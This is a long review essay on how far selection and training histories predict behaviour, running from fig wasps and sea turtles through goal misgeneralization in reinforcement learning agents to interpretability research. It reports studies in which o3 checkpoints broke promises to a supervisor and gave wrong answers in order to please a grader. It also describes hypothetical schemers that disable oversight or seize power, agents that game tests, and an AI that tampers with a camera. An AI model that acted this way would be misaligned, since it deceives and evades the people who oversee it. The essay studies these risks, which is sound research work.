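Fig wasps come close to meeting Hamilton's assumptions. A mated female crawls into a fig, lays her eggs and dies there. Her wingless sons mate inside the fig and usually die there too, while her daughters fly off to other figs. Biologists can count the dead mothers and the brood. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. This also means that inbreeding makes her more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, which further lowers the best proportion of sons.

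Edward Allen Herre took both effects into account in *Sex Ratio Adjustment in Fig Wasps* (1985). If N is the average number of mothers per fig in a species (the harmonic mean, to be exact), the prediction for a fig with n mothers is

r = [(n − 1)/n] · [(2N − 1)/(4N − 1)]

Two mothers sharing a fig should produce 17.6% sons in a species with N = 1.1, where most matings are between siblings, and 22.7% in a species with N = 3. Herre counted broods from three species in Panama. In all three, the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, and with the same number of mothers, the more inbred species had a smaller proportion of sons. The fit was not exact, but few theories in biology predict behaviour this precisely from what selection favours.

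Herre didn't need to know how a wasp adjusts the sex ratio of her brood. In 1984, the biologist Alan Grafen had named this approach the "phenotypic gambit", a bet that selection will have found some way to produce the best behaviour, whatever the genes and nerves involved. Raja, Suleman and colleagues studied how one species makes the adjustment in *The Mechanism of Sex Ratio Adjustment in a Pollinating Fig Wasp* (2008). They found that mothers laid most of their male eggs first. A mother who shares a fig has room for fewer eggs, so her proportion of sons goes up without her having to count her rivals. The same rule should give a lone mother too high a proportion of sons if something else stops her laying early, an error that Hamilton's formula doesn't predict.

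### Street lamps and giant eggs

A newly hatched sea turtle digs out of the sand at night and crawls to the sea. It finds the sea by heading for the lowest, brightest part of the horizon and away from the dark shapes of dunes and trees. On a natural beach, this leads it to the water, which reflects the moon and stars. For millions of years, "it goes to the sea" and "it goes towards the light" predicted a hatchling's behaviour equally well.

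On a beach with street lamps or hotels behind it, many sea turtle hatchlings crawl inland, where they die of exhaustion or are killed by predators or cars. *Ecological and Evolutionary Traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes the general case, in which an animal relies on a cue that used to lead to a good result but now leads to a bad one because people have changed the surroundings.

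A biologist who had never seen a lit beach could have guessed that artificial light might mislead turtle hatchlings. A hatchling has never seen the sea, so it must rely on some cue to find it, and brightness is an obvious candidate. But the biologist could not have worked out the details from the turtles' evolutionary history. In tests by Blair Witherington and Karen Bjorndal (1991), loggerhead hatchlings turned away from yellow light, while green turtle hatchlings didn't show the same aversion. Both species face the same task on similar beaches, so it took an experiment to find the difference.

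Animals sometimes respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one that selection shaped them to respond to. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at a red spot on their parent's bill. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) found that chicks pecked about a quarter more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than their own. In Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose dimpled glass resembles an enormous female's wing cases.

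When all the eggs in a nest were of ordinary size, a bird that preferred the largest available egg did as well as one that preferred eggs of exactly the right size, so selection did not favour either preference. Similarly, in Herbert Simon's example, overloading a bridge reveals the limits of its steel. The history of selection suggests that some exaggerated stimulus may trigger the behaviour, but it doesn't let us predict which one.

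### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection favours inherited mechanisms that led to more descendants in past surroundings. Animals inherit these mechanisms, which keep operating whether or not they still have that effect. For example, people like sugar because their ancestors who liked it ate more ripe fruit. Someone who eats too many sweets today is acting on that inherited liking, not miscalculating how to have more descendants.

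On this view, a forecaster should ask what used to work in the surroundings where the mechanism evolved, rather than what would now produce the most descendants. The two questions have the same answer for a fig wasp in a fig but very different answers for a person with access to contraception. The first question takes more information to answer, because the forecaster has to know what the ancestral surroundings were like and which features of them the mechanism used.

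*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an online essay, restates the distinction in terms of description length. It defines a system's "telos" as

telos = K(behaviour) + C − (length of the goal + bits needed to single out the behaviour)

where C is a constant, and the goal is the simplest one that the behaviour serves best. The extra bits prevent a cheat. A rule that scores everything as zero is very short and every behaviour serves it perfectly, but singling out one behaviour from all the others then takes a full description of the behaviour. The essay gives a pocket calculator a telos of about zero, since "give the right answer" takes as long to spell out as the calculator's behaviour. It gives humans a modest telos, and an imaginary AI that does nothing but make paperclips an enormous one.

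The last example doesn't work, because Michele Campolo's inequality applies to it. If a short program can plan the AI's actions, the AI's telos is at most slightly more than that program's length. The essay's point about people still holds. If a person's behaviour comes from many separate adaptations, naming a single goal does little to shorten the description.

### The coin at the end of the level

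In machine learning, the best-known example of a system that learned something other than its training goal is an agent that plays the simple video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

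An agent that runs to the right will sometimes bump into the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only be because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go to the wall" also fitted the training levels, because the coin always stood next to a wall. To distinguish this rule from "run right", Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going in all of them. But the system also had a critic, a separate part that estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The same training had therefore led the agent to follow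 a direction and the critic to track the wall, when the reward came from the coin.

Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese moved. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key let it open more chests. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting ones it could never use.

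A third agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its history explains why both objects attracted it, but not why colour mattered more than shape.

### Predicting the substitute

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices. They trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Some agents learned to fetch one kind of object, such as a red cross, and others one kind and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, many of which it had never seen.

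Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent, like a chess rating, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in almost 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. This only shows that the agents had stable preferences. Brown and Young also wanted to predict those preferences from the training history.

They assumed that training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity. For a single stage of training with only the goal object in the maze, their model amounts to

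new value = old value + (1.43 − old value of goal) × S(object, goal) / S(goal, goal)

where S measures how alike two objects are to this kind of network. For an agent trained to fetch red crosses, the fitted numbers raise the value of a red cross from −1.38 to 1.43. A blue cross is 0.63 times as similar to a red cross as a red cross is to itself, so its value rises by 1.76, from −1.19 to 0.57. The ratio for a red plus sign is only 0.29, so its value rises by 0.82, from −1.84 to −1.02. Values become probabilities through the exponential function, with "neither" counting as zero. Offered a blue cross and a red plus, the agent should reach the blue cross first in about 57% of mazes and the red plus in 12%, and run out of time in the rest.

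The model's values and the agents' measured scores had a rank correlation of 0.789. The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Preferences that those agents acquired in the first stage often survived the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common.

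This is impressive, but the predictions didn't come from the training history alone. Brown and Young had to observe many agents to find out that crosses are more memorable than plus signs, and that shapes are generally more memorable than colours. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite for shape and colour with their yellow gem, in a different maze, so the fitted similarities may not apply to other networks or other pictures. Brown and Young also used only one random seed for each training sequence. They show that a training history can be a good predictor for someone who has already watched many similar systems generalise.

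### Does reward become the goal?

A system trained with reward need not seek the reward itself. In the usual methods, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. A reward makes whatever computations led to the action more likely to recur. If an agent earned reward by reaching the coin, and reached it by running right, training strengthens running right. Similarly, people need not seek to spread their genes just because evolution selected for that.

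That argument shows only that reward need not become the goal. It is weaker for language models than for maze agents, because a language model has learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning starts. It can consider what the grader will reward, and if doing so raises its score, training will strengthen the habit. The habit also helps in almost every training task, whereas a trick such as running right helps in only a few.

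Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves identically to one that seeks reward, so the experimenters needed to make the two goals conflict. Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may infer that it is being tested.

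They instead trained two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
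|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership, but their choices between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

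*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. In a separate study, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as this kind of training continued.

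Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right one each time. As a side effect of the invented documents, both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than before, probably because the documents mentioned honesty so much. The results come from models without safety training and may not hold for the versions that people use.

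Above all, the experiment can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The results are enough to predict what the model will do when it thinks a grader is present, but not what it will do when it is sure that nobody is grading.

### What selection leaves open

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed their behavioural selection model in December 2025 to clarify what training does and does not determine about an AI's motives. As one of them explains in a later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the model starts from "cognitive patterns", the pieces of computation inside an AI that drive its actions. Some patterns produce actions during training that cause those patterns to be kept. The model predicts that these patterns are the most likely to influence the AI once it is in use.

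Three kinds of pattern do equally well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. Schemers want influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that training happened to reward, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

If a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge have all learned to do whatever training favours most, they act the same way throughout training but differ afterwards. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score, and a schemer might disable oversight or try to take power. A kludge would probably go on flattering people and gaming tests, without pursuing plans very different from what worked in training. So we can't tell which of the three an AI is just from seeing it cheat on a test.

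The post compares this with human variety. Curiosity, caution and the desire for status all helped some of our ancestors, but people inherit them to different degrees, and these differences affect who becomes a researcher or an entrepreneur today. Much of human motivation also comes from culture rather than genetic selection. The post predicts something similar in AI systems once they can remember, communicate and reflect for long periods, and acknowledges that reflection, which the model leaves out, might be the main cause of their motives.

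The model is therefore most useful for ruling out motives, since a motive that regularly leads to low scores is unlikely to survive training. To choose among the motives that remain, a forecaster needs another argument, such as the disputed claim that training tends to produce simple goals.

### Errors that follow from predicting text

Knowing the training objective of language models has also led to correct predictions of particular mistakes. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. From this, Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that accuracy would depend on how common a task is and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even when neither should matter.

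A shift cipher, for example, replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dot" becomes "qbg" and "dog" becomes "qbt". The rule fully determines the answer, so a perfect decoder's output would not depend on how likely the message is.

Suppose, though, that a model is slightly unsure how to decode "qbg" in "She walked the qbg". The letters favour "dot" over "dog" by 20 to 1, but "dog" is 1,000 times as likely to follow "She walked the". Bayes' rule combines these into odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "dog", although the correct decoding is "dot". A system that had learned to predict text, and decodes imperfectly, should often make this mistake, while one that had learned to decode with certainty wouldn't.

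McCoy and colleagues tested this and ten other tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences but only 13% when they were unlikely. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) then had GPT-4 write out its working one step at a time, which raised its accuracy, but it still did better on likely sentences. Later that year, McCoy and colleagues tested an early version of o1, a model OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

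| Model | Unlikely messages | Likely messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-4, writing out its steps | 26% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 47% | 92% |

The studies used different sets of messages, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but they clearly did not close as accuracy improved. o1-preview also needed less reasoning for likely messages than for unlikely ones. But it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Its extra training rewarded correct answers, and it combined new skills with old habits, much as Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first stage of training.

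These models are now old, and accuracy on a cipher this simple can't rise much above 92%, so the effect may be hard to detect in the strongest current models except on more difficult tasks. The training objective predicted the direction of the errors but not their number, which McCoy and colleagues had to measure.

### When the history is enough

Herre's later paper, *Optimality, Plasticity and Selective Regime in Fig Parasitic Wasps* (1987), helps to explain why some of these predictions succeeded. It compared 13 species of fig wasp. The proportion of sons was closest to the theoretical value when a fig contained the number of mothers that the species met most often. Species that regularly met different numbers of mothers were also better at adjusting the proportion to the number present. Selection had acted most on behaviour in common situations, and there is little opportunity for it to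 correct mistakes in situations that hardly ever arise.

However, strong selection in familiar surroundings isn't enough to predict behaviour. The CoinRun agents practised for hundreds of millions of steps, and the levels with a moved coin looked almost the same as the original ones. But selection can rule out only behaviours that score worse, and "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward every time on the original levels, so no amount of practice there could separate them.

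*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives an example in which more careful training doesn't help. If people label every training example correctly, an AI may learn to give either the correct label or the label a person would give. The two policies agree on all the training data but disagree on cases that would fool a person.

Small changes to the training levels can remove an ambiguity of this kind. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agents to find coins anywhere. In the mazes, though, Langosco's agents kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

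A history of selection or training can predict behaviour even if several mechanisms would have passed the test, as long as all the likely ones produce the same behaviour in the case in question. A fig wasp might count her rivals or might lay her sons first. In an ordinary fig, both methods lead to more sons when there are more mothers, so Hamilton's theory works whichever one she uses. The methods give different results for a lone mother who lays only a few eggs, so predicting her brood requires knowing which one she uses. Similarly, we can predict that an AI will try to score well on next week's training tasks whether it is a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge, but what it will do with unsupervised access to a bank account could depend on which it is.

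A complete record of training contains far more information than a summary such as "it learned to predict text". *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an attempt to use such a record. The experimenters trained a small language model with 12.2 million parameters and saved 882 gigabytes of records, covering nearly every change to its parameters and the passage of text that caused it. They then looked for neurons whose largest changes came from passages containing a particular word.

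One neuron near the output stood out for the word "war". When the experimenters switched it off, the model's prediction changed in 130 of the 232 cases where it predicted "war" with the neuron on, off, or both. They hadn't been able to find this neuron from its activity in the finished model. The method failed for a neuron near the input. Switching that neuron off affected predictions of 330 different words and symbols, but they had identified only eight of these from the training record. Even with the whole training history, they had to switch neurons off to learn which of their inferences were right.

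## What does examining the mechanism add, and what does it cost?

Switching neurons off is one way to study a program's mechanism. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict what the program will do with inputs it has been neither tested on nor selected to handle. For instance, anyone who reads Shah's tic-tac-toe table can predict that it will play the reversed game badly.

A neural network is as open to inspection as the table, since its owners can read every number in it, but working out what those numbers do is hard.

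### Tracing a sum through a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They compare their task to a biologist's because simple training algorithms have produced intricate networks, much as the simple principles of evolution have produced intricate organisms. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which had designed the training, but they still had to investigate how the model added two numbers.

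A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers traced how features affected one another to produce the answer. These traces describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them on the original model by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether its answer changed as expected.

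Given 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other handles the last digits and includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

The same feature was active in texts that contained no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and, judging by earlier rows, would last about 39 minutes. In a list of references, it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

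It would be hard to guess from the training objective that interfering with simple arithmetic would change the date of a citation. Knowing the mechanism makes the result unsurprising and lets us predict similar errors in other texts that require the same sum.

People can also infer the wrong mechanism from the training objective. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes in advance, though its training to predict one word at a time might lead one to expect it to improvise until the end of each line. After a line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the next line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined,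 either because the model doesn't always plan or because the substitute model they used to study it missed some of the plans.

Lindsey and colleagues say that when such a trace works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those leave out a lot, such as how the model recognises that a list of references calls for addition. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another.

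The model also often does the same job in several ways at once. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but it also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin". So even if we understand one route correctly, we can't predict from it what will happen if that route fails. The researchers also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

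### Do explanations help anyone predict?

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace showed that it had used a different method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

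Someone who believed the model's account would still predict 95, and would be right about most other simple sums. The false explanation would fail only where the two methods give different answers, for example if the size estimate were too rough to pick out the right number ending in 5. A good test of an explanation therefore has to include cases where rival explanations make different predictions.

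Earlier experiments tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's answers to new questions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried five methods of explanation and found clear benefits in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not show which ones helped. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, replaced the people with a language model and used questions on twelve safety-related topics. Averaged over the topics, none of the four kinds of explanation tested improved predictions compared with no explanation.

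Those explanations included highlighted words and the model's own stated reasons, but not traced mechanisms like the one for addition. The results are also several years old. They are a good reason to measure whether an explanation improves prediction, but they don't show that knowing the mechanism is useless. More recent work replaces the human or artificial reader with a calculation that takes the explanation as input and produces a guarantee or an estimate.

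### Proving what a small network will do

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all possible lists.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, such lists, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But there are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers, too many for any computer to try.

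A shorter proof uses the network's structure. The network has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. When a number goes up by one, its weight more than triples, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

Suppose the list is 10, 20, 63, 40. The proof has to treat the last number separately because the network produces its answer at that position. If the network correctly outputs 63 for both 10, 10, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40, it will also do so for the original list, roughly because its output is built from an average. (The full proof also covers some further combinations of the same numbers.) Checking lists with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, which makes the work proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴.

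Approximating the network can make the proofs shorter still. For example, one might assume that a number's weight depends only on its size, and then allow for the worst possible effect of everything this leaves out.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
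| Approximate the network as well | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate it with less careful limits on the errors | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows describe the same networks, so the lower figures come from weaker proofs, not worse performance. The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose an error has two parts that both depend on the largest number in the list. If we take the worst case of each part separately, we may be assuming that the largest number is 63 for one part and 12 for the other, which can't happen. The more careful method avoids much of this by using the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary.

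Gross and colleagues tried 102 methods of proof, and tested the approach on another 604 networks that read lists of other lengths. They measured understanding by counting the free numbers a proof still had to fill in by checking the network. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these, so they used more understanding, but they usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the approximation described more accurately. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, by how much it lets one prove and how short the proof is.

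The approach has a serious problem with small errors that have no known pattern. Suppose 100 parts of a network each shift the result by one unit, up or down. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 10 units, but a proof that doesn't include information about the directions has to allow for 100. In these networks, approximating three of the matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

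A guarantee of this kind also requires stating the right answer exactly, which is easy for "output the largest number" but much harder for "give sound medical advice". The networks were tiny, and the proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about them. Gross and colleagues propose replacing the worst case with the typical case as one remedy for the accumulation of errors.

### Explanations without proof

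Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But there are about 250,000 ways to split an even number close to a million into two odd numbers, and about one in seven odd numbers of that size is prime. If the two halves of each split were independent, about 5,000 of the splits would consist of two primes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did.

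The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to explain neural networks with arguments of this kind, estimating a network's behaviour from its structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. Such an estimate could be especially useful for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of the disaster by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. The answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent, which one would have to establish by understanding the mechanism.

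An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. The central conjecture of ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* is that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the network. This would be easy to believe if explanations were always smaller than their networks. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and one might hope that explaining why it associates "happy" with "smile" would take no more than 175 billion parameters. Training could then search for both the network and its explanation, and a random search would find the explanation at least as quickly as the network.

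The Game of Life shows that an explanation can be larger than what it explains. The game's rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for some regularity in its behaviour might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to write down, one for each cell. Other regularities might require far larger patterns. As with Rule 54, the rules determine everything that happens, but an explanation may still have to include these patterns to be useful to a bounded predictor.

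ARC argues that the search can still take little compute. Suppose two arrangements of cells occur together unusually often because of gliders, which in this game travel diagonally across the grid. Gliders can cause a strong correlation only if they often arise from random starting cells, so someone who simulates as many random cells as the original program does will find gliders just as quickly as the program produces them. The search takes about as much compute as running the program, even though the rules don't contain a description of the glider.

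The same reasoning applies to the 250-cell pattern, which would occur at about one place in 10⁷⁵ if it arose only by chance in the starting cells. A regularity that depended on it would then show up only on an enormous grid, and running that grid would take far more computation than looking for the pattern. If the rules tend to produce the pattern from other starting cells, it will appear sooner in a simulation.

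The argument is ingenious, but like Levin's search, it assumes that the searcher can recognise the answer. Someone could find a glider without knowing that gliders explain the correlation, and ARC acknowledges that it first needs a formal definition of an explanation. ARC also presents the conjecture only as plausible, because it hasn't found a clear counterexample.

### Competing with trial runs

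By 2025, ARC had a more precise version. Suppose we want to know a network's average output and can afford N runs. Averaging N randomly chosen runs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var measures how much the output varies from one input to another. The matching sampling principle says that, with the right explanation, an estimate based on structure can do at least as well in about the same computing time:

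average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ Var/N

The explanation may be about as large as the network, but not much larger. It can't just state the answer, because the same explanation has to work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

Suppose a program reads 100 bits, only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 for 49% of inputs. Reliably distinguishing 49% from 50% would take about 10,000 random runs. An explanation that identifies the ten relevant bits lets us get the exact figure by trying their 1,024 combinations. It doesn't explain why the figure is 49%, and there may be nothing more to explain. Some of the behaviour is an accident of which program this happens to be, and we can only find it out by doing the computation. If a program is computationally irreducible, nearly all of its behaviour may be like this.

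Under a stronger version of the principle, a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds an explanation as it goes, in time roughly proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, training and explaining a network would together use twice as much computing time as training alone. The explanation might be as unreadable to people as the network itself, so the aim is to help a computer make better predictions.

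This plan uses a program's origin to find its mechanism. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that explaining trained networks will probably require access to their training history, because training produces their important structure. Using that history might save a lot of searching.

So far, ARC has succeeded with networks that haven't had any training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the result. The networks consist of layers that multiply their inputs by random weights and replace negative results with zero. The method never runs the network on an input. It starts with a bell curve for the possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes its centre and spread, along with the most important departures from the bell shape. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate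 than random runs over a wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. (It often took longer by the clock, because the code wasn't optimised.)

The method works because the weights are random, which is a fact about where they came from. Training makes some of the smaller departures from the bell curve important, and the calculation would need information about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the explanation as training changes the network, to be much harder. *Estimating the expected output* adds that even for random networks, nobody yet knows whether such methods can do as well as random runs when the network is very deep or very narrow.

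### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

Trained networks can be hard to explain even when they are small. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

The simplest example in ARC's account is a ten-parameter network that picks the second-largest of two numbers, x and y, which is the smaller one. Its choice depends on whether a·x − b·y is positive or negative, where a and b are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair (x, y) falls in. In four of the regions, any difference between a and b helps the network give the right answer. In the other two, a and b need to be equal, but they agree only to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong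 only when x and y are almost equal, for about one pair in 13,000 (2π × 2,048). This is very close to the error rate in tests. Finding this rate through testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also counts how much coincidence the explanation leaves unexplained, in bits. The ten signs and four sizes it checked count for one bit each, as do the four comparisons between a and b. The two close matches count for 11 bits each, because each had a chance of about one in 2¹¹. The total is 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network, so that training can account for everything the explanation takes for granted. ARC thinks 40 is plausibly about right here.

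The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method soon becomes impractical. The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC explained it by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of random runs.

This approach has so far failed on a network with 432 parameters, which tries to pick out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, and another tracks the largest number when one recent entry is left out. If the entry left out is the largest, the result is the second-largest, so this is a sensible way to do the task. ARC used the idea to design a network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the original network are densely connected to one another,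 and ARC can't derive the 95.3% from what it knows. Readers have since described more of the network's behaviour, and ARC asked one of them whether the description could be turned into an estimate of accuracy.

Anyone can measure the network's accuracy in almost no time by running it on many random lists. Studying its mechanism takes far more work if the goal is only to learn an average over familiar inputs. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough if a method based on mechanism could match random runs on most of the larger networks in the collection, because that method might also estimate things that can't be measured with random runs, such as how often a very rare failure occurs.

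### What would count as an explanation?

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 later published a series of doubts about its plans, including one about facts that a network has simply learned from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. An explanation has to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" in this way, we can't use it to predict whether the model will keep behaving well.

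The search could also find an explanation that goes beyond what the model learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately, but finding it would mean rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never did. Explaining the model could then take far more work than training it.

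Another doubt concerns explanations by purpose. We expect to find food in a shop because competent people have the job of putting it there, and we seldom need to know how they do it. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a security camera shows the diamond in place. We could explain the picture by saying that the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond, but that would be true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. Some explanations by purpose seem unavoidable in a world full of people and other agents, and the former researcher had never found out which ones ARC would accept.

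ARC responded in 2026 by separating facts about the data from facts about the computation. It now hopes to explain everything that follows from the computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. It accepts some facts about the data without explanation, and prefers these to be the simplest ones from which the network's performance follows. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up very few parameters. "This model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because stating it requires specifying the model, which makes it about as complicated as the model itself.

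This is a good answer in principle, and it uses description length to decide what needs explaining. But it requires ARC to explain the computation, which it can't yet do for a model with 432 parameters, and ARC accepts that the new version is more ambitious. ARC also concedes that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, explaining the first AI won't guarantee that the second is safe.

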